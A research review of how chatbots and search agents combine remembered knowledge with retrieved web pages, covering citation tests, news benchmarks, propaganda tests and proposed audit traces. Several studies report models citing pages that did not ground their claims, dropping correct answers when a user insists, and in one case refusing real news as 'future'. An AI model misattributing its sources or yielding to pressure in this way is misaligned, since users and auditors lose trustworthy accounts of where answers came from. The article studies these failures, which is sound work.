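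Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a model built for RAG. They took a few words from one of its answers, added them to a different page and ran the model again. Among the answers that repeated the original words, the model cited the altered page 12% of the time when it was a random page, and 57% when it was a relevant page the model had not cited before.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control with no planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Citations moved to the altered document for 14.0%,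 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly with rewards for correct answers, did no better, though the test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

These experiments show that a citation can be unreliable evidence of where a claim came from, but not that the claim came from memory. The model could have learned the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation just by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the doctored page contained the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

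### Searching with an answer in mind

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) studies search agents, which are models that can search and open pages repeatedly before answering. It argues that these agents often form a hypothesis from what they learned in training and use search mainly to confirm it. The paper calls this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence.

The first test removed all tools. Six models attempted questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require long searches, and three other benchmarks. A question counted as correct if any of a model's four attempts was right. On BrowseComp, the scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5, which reached 73.0% with tools. This scoring favors high scores from memory, because the models were told to guess when unsure and were not penalized for wrong guesses.

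The second test kept the search tool but removed every page that supported the correct answer. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of labelled documents. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were searching for confirmation. When the pages were removed, the models failed to give many answers that they could produce from memory, which suggests they weren't simply writing down what they remembered. A confirming page can therefore be a cause of an answer even when the model thought of the answer first, because the model might have dropped the answer without the page.

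Other factors may explain some of the fall. Without tools, the models had instructions to commit to their best answer, while with tools most of them had instructions to investigate rigorously and cross-check sources. The library also still contained misleading pages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which models answered some scientific questions correctly from memory but wrongly once they had retrieved text.

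Fan and colleagues also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page. When a search did return a supporting page, the four models used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. However, reasoning isn't the same as recall, because a model can reach a new idea by combining clues in the question. The pattern may also be specific to such puzzles. In the everyday conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT and Claude took most new query terms from the conversation and relatively few from what they had learned in training.

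*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' account. Liu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, including three built on models that Fan and colleagues also tested. Accuracy rose with the share of relevant documents an agent had retrieved, with a correlation of 0.99. On the same question, agents were usually right when they found the decisive documents and almost never right when they missed them.

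The two accounts are compatible, because an agent that already has the right name in memory can search for it directly and is more likely to find the page. A high correlation between retrieval and accuracy therefore doesn't show that the agent learned the answer from the page. Questions the model can't answer from memory are a better test.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 such questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and removed famous events and answers likely to change. Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to solve. The answer to one is the title of a film by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting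 method. Reviewers rejected a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent evidence.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows the eleven models' scores with tools, alongside the BrowseComp-Plus results for the six models tested with supporting pages removed. Figures are percentages except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

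| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, no tools | BrowseComp-Plus, supporting pages removed | BrowseComp, with tools | LiveBrowseComp, with tools | Fall between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | – | – | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
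| DeepSeek v3.2 | – | – | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

In the two BrowseComp-Plus columns, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts was right. The other scores are averages over four attempts, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, describes a chart in which nine models without tools scored from 11% to 44.5% on the older questions.

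The paper's abstract gives the fall as 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its table imply 13.8 to 35.8. Human solvers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. Since people found the two benchmarks about equally hard, Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to models no longer getting help from memory.

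That comparison makes it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder, but the drop in scores could have other causes. For example, the search service that all the models used may cover obscure recent pages poorly. The size of the drop also doesn't closely match how much the models remembered. MiniMax M2.5 answered nearly twice as many of the older questions from memory as GLM 5.1 did, yet its score fell slightly less.

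The results also show that models can find information they don't already have. Eight of the eleven models solved a larger share of LiveBrowseComp than the human solvers did, and memory could account for less than two points of any model's score. When a question's answer is both recent and obscure, a correct answer with a full log very probably depends on what the model retrieved. A full log is much weaker evidence of that dependence when the facts are older or better known.

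### Which claims the retrieved pages support

Benchmark questions have one short answer, but an ordinary chatbot response may mix remembered and retrieved statements in one paragraph. Amani and colleagues looked for this mixture in the donated conversations and in their own tests through the providers' APIs.

The researchers first had a language model split each response into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. For example, "Brandt, who joined in 2019, became chief executive in September 2026" would become one claim about joining and another about the promotion. They then downloaded the cited and retrieved pages and had a language model judge whether any page supported each claim. They checked the citation directly after the claim first, then the response's other citations, and finally pages that the search had returned but the response didn't cite.

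The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from pages that the model retrieved but didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% of claims were ungrounded, meaning that no cited or retrieved page supported them.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini with web search, rated the claims' factuality from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the donated conversations:

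| Platform | Supported by the claim's own citation | Supported by another citation | Supported only by an uncited page | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Ungrounded claims scored lowest on every platform and for all three models in the API tests, though for Claude the difference could be due to chance. Part of the gap comes from the method, so it doesn't by itself show that memory is less accurate than retrieval. A false claim is less likely to have a page that supports it, wherever the claim came from. The rater could also search the web, so claims with a supporting page were easier to confirm.

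The judgments of support are uncertain. On 30 examples, the judge model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time. But the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, scoring 0.167 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even if every judgment were correct, an ungrounded claim would be only a rough sign that the model had recalled it. The model may have worked the claim out from several pages, for instance by subtracting one date from another, or it may have misread a page. It could also have taken the claim from the user's message, saved user memory or a page missing from the log. A website may have changed before the researchers downloaded it, and some advice and opinions have no supporting page.

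A model may also write a claim from memory that a retrieved page happens to support, as in the August answer about Adler. The 14% to 53% of claims supported only by uncited pages could include some that the model took from those pages and others that it recalled and that only happen to match. The share of recalled claims could therefore be lower or higher than the share of ungrounded ones.

### Does familiar content stop a model from reading?

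In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) proposes a possible explanation for why a model might search and still answer from memory. The paper is mostly about how much an index reduces the number of pages an agent must read, but its experiments also compare familiar and unfamiliar content. Mainen suggests that when the content is familiar, the model can produce a plausible answer from memory before it has finished looking the answer up, and it then acts on that answer instead of the page.

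In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini had to find an item in a paged collection, read its value and submit it. The collections contained random strings, numbers or encyclopedia facts about English words. With a single-level index, the model saw one list of which items were on which page. With a two-level index, it had to choose a section, then a page within it.

With the two-level index and 200 encyclopedia facts, the model succeeded in 27% of 30 trials, and in more than half of the trials it never read a page of facts. With 500 items, its success rate was 43% for facts, 90% for random strings and 100% for numbers.

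Familiarity alone can't be what stopped the model from reading. With the single-level index in the same experiments, the model found the encyclopedia facts in every trial with up to 200 items and in 90% of trials with 500, even though the facts were just as familiar.

The numbers should also have caused trouble, because the value of item 247 was 247 and the model could have answered without opening a page. Yet it read exactly one page and gave the correct answer every time. Mainen suggests that the numbers were abstract enough for the model to follow the procedure, but this doesn't explain why it would be less likely to rely on an obvious answer than on a half-remembered fact about acetylene.

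Another problem is that every failed trial with 200 or 500 facts ran out of its 100,000-token budget. With 200 facts, 22 of the 30 trials ran out and eight succeeded. With 500, 17 ran out and 13 succeeded. A model that relied on its memory could have submitted an answer at once, using few tokens.

GPT-4o-mini may instead have been bad at choosing a section from alphabetical ranges. The encyclopedia index listed ranges of words, while the other two listed ranges of numbers. Each section held 100 items, so the collapse at 200 came when the model first had to choose between sections. Repeating the experiment with invented words and facts would separate the two explanations. Mainen also tested the newer GPT-5.4, but only on random strings, so the results don't show whether familiar content would cause it trouble.

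Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the competition between a model's memory and the passages it is given more directly. They chose questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and gave it passages containing the right answer. In some runs, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. Given the same passages, one of the four models, Nemotron, was 16.1 percentage points less accurate when its earlier answer was included. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for GPT-OSS-120B. When this insistence made GPT-OSS-120B lose a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

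The wrong answer in this experiment came from memory, but it was also written out in the conversation, so the results may overstate how much a fact influences the model when it is only remembered. They apply more directly to follow-up questions. If a chatbot says that Adler heads company X and the user asks it to check, the old answer will still be in the model's input when the search results arrive.

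In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues let two models search and put the page with the answer at the top of the first results. The models often didn't open the page, but a log of the search results would still list it, even though the model had seen only its title and a 500-character preview.

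## How reliable current-affairs answers from memory are

An answer from memory can be correct, but its reliability depends on what the user asks and how much has happened since the training cut-off. Several researchers have measured this by testing models on recent changes and news, usually both with and without search.

### Four ways to get the news wrong

An answer from memory may be wrong because the fact has changed since the model was trained. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the record for the most Album of the Year wins, which Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared with four each until February 2024. A model trained only on text from before then would still report a tie.

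The event may be missing from the model's training data. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, built a test from BBC News reports. One question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the Indian city of Kanpur, an accident the BBC reported in February 2026. A model trained before then has no outdated answer to give, so without search it can only guess or decline.

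A question may contain a false premise. In another question, Suzgun and colleagues asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One of the options was "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", the BBC's description of the nine people who died. A model whose training data doesn't cover the avalanche can't check the question from memory.

Finally, the model may misjudge today's date. If a user asks in December 2026 who won last year's election in some country, a model that assumes it is still 2025 will name the winner from 2024. A model may also dismiss real news as impossible, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it declined to answer some of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions because they mentioned a "future" date. Providers can put the date in the harness instructions, but that doesn't give the model information about events since its cut-off.

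### When the fact has changed

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how two small commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, handle facts that have changed. The test had 783 stable questions, each about a fact tied to a particular time before May 2024, when GPT-5-mini's training data ended. Each model answered these questions once with search off and once with search available.

Kale made another 288 questions about the present by rewriting stable ones, for example turning "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021" into "Who is the current CEO of Company X". Kale kept a question only if its answer had changed after February 2025, the later of the two models' cut-offs, and one of the top two Google results contained the new answer. The models answered these questions on November 13 and 14, 2025, with at most two searches per question.

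| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts, search off | 52.3% correct | 41.4% correct |
| Stable facts, search available | 84.6% correct | 74.7% correct |
| Changed facts, search available | 68.4% correct | 60.8% correct |
| Changed facts: answers without a search | 36, none correct | 26, none correct |
| Changed facts: wrong answers after a search | 55 | 87 |

The last row is calculated from the others. GPT-5-mini answered 68.4% of 288 questions correctly, so it got about 91 wrong. Skipped searches account for 36 of those errors, or 40%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they account for 26 of about 113, or 23%. Most of both models' errors therefore came after a search.

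When the models did search, GPT-5-mini was right 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 67%. If they had done equally well on the questions they answered without searching, GPT-5-mini would have got about 28 more right and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 17 more. Forcing a search every time would therefore have left most of the errors uncorrected.

Kale blames weak search queries for the remaining errors, but didn't examine the pages the models retrieved. The models may instead have found the right page and misread it, or stuck with the name they remembered. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because the scoring required an exact match with the accepted wording. Accuracy was lower when a model searched twice than when it searched once, but that could be because harder questions led to more searches.

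The models skipped the search on 12.5% and 9% of the changed facts. The rates may be higher in ordinary use, because every question tested contained a cue such as "currently", and models tend to search more often when a question includes one.

That none of the unsearched answers were correct is a result of how Kale chose the questions. The set included only facts that had changed after both cut-offs, so memory could hardly have produced a right answer. For questions about current facts in general, the accuracy of memory is roughly

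accuracy = share of facts that haven't changed × accuracy on those facts

If one in ten chief executives leaves each year, a model that knew all of them at its cut-off would be correct for 90% of them a year later and about 81% after two years. However, people are probably more likely to ask who runs a company just after a new chief executive takes over, so the share of wrong answers users receive could be much higher than these figures imply.

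### Accuracy rose, but stated confidence got worse

For the stable questions, Kale also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 1. One way to judge these numbers is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. With search available, the Brier score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.17 to 0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured among answers given with similar confidence, also grew, from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

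Overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's Brier score of 0.31 on the stable questions with search available, although Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident. The model got 15.4% of those questions wrong, so it would have scored only 0.154 even if it had claimed complete certainty every time. To reach 0.31, it must also have given low confidence to many correct answers, unless one of the published figures is wrong.

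The paper's figures may contain an error. In its breakdown, GPT-5-mini searched on 681 stable questions and got 505 of those right. Even if it had answered the other 102 perfectly, its overall accuracy would have been 77.5%, not the reported 84.6%. The figures for the changed facts don't depend on this breakdown. But how much search worsened the models' stated confidence, and in which direction, is less certain than the paper suggests.

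### News from after the cut-off

Suzgun and colleagues tested six models on 2,100 questions about BBC news published between February 9 and 22, 2026. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from each day's articles on the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Each question stated the date and offered five possible answers. All the models' training data ended before the test began.

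With search on, the models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models often found English pages about the same topic that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the English sources gave 10% to 12%.

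The researchers then turned search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 averaged 12.2 errors on the 25 daily questions, up from 0.8 with search.

A score of 51% to 61% without search may seem high for news the models had never seen, but a model that picks at random among five options will be right 20% of the time. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then

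score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 5

Scores of 51% and 61% correspond to *k* values of about 39% and 51%. The true shares are probably lower, because a model can often rule out implausible options. Some questions about news stories also ask for old facts. For instance, one question about a Turkish mayor's resignation asked when the mayor's district was created.

In a one-day check in April 2026, removing the answer options lowered the models' accuracy from 86.9% to about 71%, even with search on. Suzgun and colleagues didn't run this check with search off.

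*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on open-ended questions without search. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from groups of articles about the same event, so answering usually meant combining several reports. A person checked the questions and kept 200 about events in November and December 2025. With search on, a model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The table also shows how the models did without search on FreshQA, an older set of 600 fixed questions, some of whose answers change over time.

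| Model | LiveNewsBench, search off | LiveNewsBench, search on | FreshQA, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Without search, every model answered fewer than a quarter of the recent news questions correctly, and some of the correct answers were educated guesses. When asked which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats, several models correctly named the CIA, apparently because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

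GPT-5.2 correctly answered nearly three-quarters of FreshQA's questions from memory, including 47.4% of the ones about fast-changing facts. Using an older test of "current" knowledge such as FreshQA to measure search would therefore credit search with many answers the model could give without it.

How much search helps also depends on the search system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' search tool but 40% with Anthropic's, while GPT-5.2 improved from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's. The companies' tools didn't have the same limits on searches, so the comparison isn't exact. Some models also struggled to use the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search or page requests in the wrong format in 44% of cases.

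A more recent run suggests that newer models can learn the answers to this test in training too. Braintrust, which sells AI-testing software, compared commercial search services on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions in *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026). Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about events in May 2025 but only 34% of those about December 2025, perhaps because its training data covered the older events more fully. This is a commercial comparison, though, and independent researchers would need to repeat it before anyone relied on the exact figures.

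### Whether users prefer answers with search

When Search Arena compared answers from a model without search to search-enabled answers, users preferred the search-enabled ones, especially for factual lookups. If users had no real preference, a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues also ran the reverse trial on their general chatbot site, where users don't expect a model to search. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search and hid the links so that users couldn't tell which was which. Over 544 comparisons, users chose the answer with search 26% of the time and the one without it 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. But for factual lookups, users tended to prefer the search-enabled version.

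So people seem to prefer search specifically for the kinds of question where memory is most likely to fail, even when no links are visible. However, these votes are a rough guide to quality. When three experts judged 100 of the site's comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### When search makes an answer worse

A model that searches can pick up falsehoods it would not have produced from memory. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, tests chatbots with false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

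Over the same period, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. In 2024, the chatbots therefore repeated the false claim in about 26% of the prompts they answered. The increase from 26% to 35% is much smaller than the increase in the headline figures. The audits compared chatbots from different years, not the same chatbot with and without search, so they can't show how much of the change was due to search.

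Individual cases are easier to trace. NewsGuard later asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek cited a May 2026 article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated its false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site that reportedly belongs to a network controlled by the Chinese government. Both answers linked to real pages that contained the falsehood.

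Pages written in good faith can also mislead a model, because old reports stay online after the facts change. Hu and colleagues gave models questions about fast-changing facts and studied the wrong answers from the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each wrong answer, they first gave the model only the pages that contained the right answer. If it then answered correctly, they added the other search results back and asked again. In the most common type of failure, the model answered correctly from the right pages alone but incorrectly when it also received conflicting ones.

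Suzgun and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They attributed 71.5% of the errors on BBC questions to the models finding no useful page, or finding a related page with different details. The difference in questions between the two tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Many of the BBC questions depended on a local detail that few pages reported, while a large share of Hu and colleagues' questions came from a set that experts had refined until leading models kept failing.

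Search previews can be out of date even when the pages themselves are current, and a model often reads only the previews. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), openly available models gave outdated answers to 20.2% of sports questions when they relied on previews alone, but in only one of 48 cases when they cited a page they had opened. The models chose which pages to open, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. Search still raised these models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

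*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that search sometimes does not make answers more accurate. The study used an automated fact-checker to score models' answers, with and without search, to questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score was 0.026 lower with search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's score barely changed, and only Gemini 3.1's clearly improved, by 0.049. In Amani and colleagues' quality ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's factuality also did not improve with search.

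But most *WildSEEK* questions are not about news. They include "Foods high in protein" and "When was the first child labor law passed?", which a model can answer well from memory. On the fast-changing facts that Hu and colleagues tested, search raised the same Claude model's accuracy from 25.0% to 51.4% and GPT-5.4's from 48.6% to 70.1%. All 13 models they tested improved, although some only slightly. The percentages imply a test of only 144 questions, but a gain as large as Claude's is unlikely to be due to chance.

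Kale also found that, among the stable questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, searching turned 246 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones. So for most factual questions, the risk of picking up an error from search seems much smaller than the risk of relying on memory. The risk from search may be larger for topics where someone is deliberately spreading falsehoods.

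Search doesn't reliably correct a false premise either. Suzgun and colleagues gave four models 100 questions each. Every question changed one detail of a real news story and included the option "Insufficient information to answer". The models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, though both could search. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The questions were designed to mislead, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

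### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

A test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard was more favourable to chatbots. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers took 15 false stories that China, Russia, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

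On average, the chatbots rejected false stories about three-quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong.

NPR also found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines. For this comparison, a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the story uncritically. These standards are similar but not the same, because a search engine can pass by listing one good article among several bad ones, while a chatbot has to write an answer.

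The test doesn't separate answers based on a search from answers based on memory. All six chatbots had internet access, but NPR doesn't report which answers involved a search or include a run with search off. A chatbot would probably have needed to search to find details of the attack on the monastery, which happened only weeks earlier. But a model trained on material about the war and earlier Russian disinformation could have answered skeptically without searching. Some models' training data may also have included the older stories and articles debunking them. One researcher told NPR that having such articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers.

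Search may have helped some answers and hurt others. ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported number of signatures on the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, which suggests that it had looked at the claim's source. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft says its own summaries are based on search results. However, the summaries and chatbots differ in their models, instructions and length, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search.

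Asking the same chatbots the same 30 questions with search off would show how many of the false stories they can reject from memory. The most informative stories would be those that first appeared after each model's training cut-off.

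## What an auditor would need

An answer is auditable if someone other than the provider or the user can establish whether retrieval took place, what text the model read, and which claims in the answer rest on that text. Anyone can check whether a model correctly named the head of company X, but an auditor wants to know how the model arrived at the name, because a model that was right by luck may get the next question wrong and a publisher may deserve credit.

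If the model answered from recall, there is no source to check. A reader can look for a page that agrees with the answer, but can't tell how old the model's information is. If the model retrieved a page without disclosing it, nobody outside the provider can identify that source, so readers can't trace an error back to, say, a hoax or an outdated announcement.

Omitting pages from a log makes attribution look better than it is. If a model reads ten pages and cites three, the attribution gap that Strauss and colleagues measure is seven pages. If the provider deletes the seven uncited pages from the log, the measured gap falls to zero, although the answer is the same. Ranking providers by this gap therefore rewards the ones that disclose least.

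### One answer, three investigators

Suppose that on December 5, 2026, a user asks a chatbot who heads company X. The model's training data end in May. The chatbot replies, "Brandt took over in September, after the board lost confidence in Adler." The answer has no link, and the log is empty. One newspaper was the first to report that the board had lost confidence in Adler.

The newspaper probably doesn't know that this answer exists. If the user sends it a copy, the newspaper can search its server records for visits by the provider's software. A visit a second or two after the question would suggest that the model read the article. Finding no visit would prove little, since the model could have read a saved copy or another site's version of the story. The newspaper also can't show that the claim came from its article, rather than from one of the many that repeated it, unless the wording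 matches.

A researcher can also infer that the information almost certainly reached the model after training, because the event happened in September and the training data end in May. The researcher can ask the user for the whole conversation, check for saved memories and put similar questions to the chatbot, but none of this will recover the page. If the answer had been "Adler", the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had received outside information, because it could have recalled that name from training or read it on an outdated page.

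A regulator with the power to demand internal records could find out whether the model searched and what text was in its input, if the company had kept those records. Even the full input wouldn't show which claims depend on which page. To test that, someone would have to remove the newspaper's article from the input and run the same model again. This requires the saved text, the harness instructions and a model that is still available, but OpenAI has already retired the GPT-4o search models from the Search Arena study.

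### A standard trace

Strauss and colleagues propose that providers return a standard trace, or record, of every retrieval step. They suggest building on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. The trace would cover the query, the retrieval, any re-ranking of the results and the citations. Each document would carry a stable identifier and a relevance score from the search to the final response.

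The identifier would typically be a hash of the page's address, a short string that a program computes from it. The same address always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the address from the hash alone. The relevance score is the number the search system uses to rank each result. With these two fields, anyone inspecting the trace could list every page the model saw, check which ones the answer cited, and compare their scores with those of the pages it didn't cite. If the answer cited a page that scored 0.40 and left out one that scored 0.95, the auditor would have a reason to ask why.

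The search system computes the score before the model writes the answer, so the score measures how well a page matched the query, not how much the answer relied on the page. Search systems also use different scales, so scores are difficult to compare between providers.

OpenTelemetry now has something close to what Strauss and colleagues asked for. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for such records, lists a retrieval span among the additions in version 1.40 of the conventions. Using the field names in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a record of one search about company X might look like this:

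```
gen_ai.operation.name:        retrieval
gen_ai.provider.name:         example_provider
gen_ai.request.model:         example_model
gen_ai.retrieval.query.text:  company X CEO 2026
gen_ai.retrieval.documents:
    id: 9f2c41d7    score: 0.95
    id: 4b7a08e3    score: 0.61
```

An auditor most needs the query and the documents, but OpenTelemetry marks both as "Opt-In", so software omits them unless someone switches them on. A document's identifier can also be any unique string. One of OpenTelemetry's examples is "doc_123", from which an outsider couldn't tell which page the model read.

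A more basic limitation is that the conventions rely on what the software requesting a search can record. A developer who runs their own search system can record every result, but when the search runs on OpenAI's or Google's servers, the developer can record only what the provider sends back. A developer could follow the conventions fully and still have no record of a search the provider didn't disclose. The proposal therefore depends on providers agreeing to pass the fields on.

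The conventions are also still changing. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, they had moved to their own repository by November 2026, and TrueFoundry reports that the repository still marks them as "Development". *Gen AI* lists no field for the training cut-off or for recording that the model did not search. A trace without a retrieval span is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an empty log, because the model may have answered from memory or the developer may have switched off that part of the recording.

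The time of the answer may also be missing, though this is a smaller problem. OpenTelemetry spans include start and end times, but a provider that returned only the two fields Strauss and colleagues propose would leave them out. The table shows entries that would fill these gaps, with values for two answers to the question about company X. The entry names are invented.

| Added entry | "Brandt", after a search | "Adler", from memory |
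|---|---|---|
| Time of answer | December 5, 2026, 10:14 UTC | December 5, 2026, 10:16 UTC |
| Training cut-off | May 31, 2026 | May 31, 2026 |
| Search setting | Optional | Optional |
| Search calls made | 2 | 0 |
| Other outside text in the input | None | None |
| When the provider fetched each page | One time per page | – |
| Hash of the text the model read | One hash per page | – |

The zero is the most useful entry for a no-search answer because it records a definite claim by the provider that an outside test could prove false, whereas a provider that leaves the log empty has claimed nothing. The row for other outside text would cover data feeds, saved user memory and pages from earlier turns, because a zero could be true but misleading if the model had used any of these.

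### Objections to fuller records

Search queries can reveal private matters, such as an illness the user asked about. OpenTelemetry warns that query text may contain sensitive information and advises against recording full inputs and outputs by default. Hashing the addresses doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. But the privacy risk comes mainly from sharing records with third parties. Users already know what they asked, so showing them the log of their own answer reveals little, and a statement that the model made no search reveals nothing about the user.

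The EU has already had to decide how much search data a company may withhold. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* that Google licenses ranking, query, click and view data from its European search service under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data, which providers of AI chatbots and rival search engines can obtain. The law is a precedent for sharing search records, but the data cover what people did on Google Search and don't include what a chatbot read before it answered, which an auditor would need.

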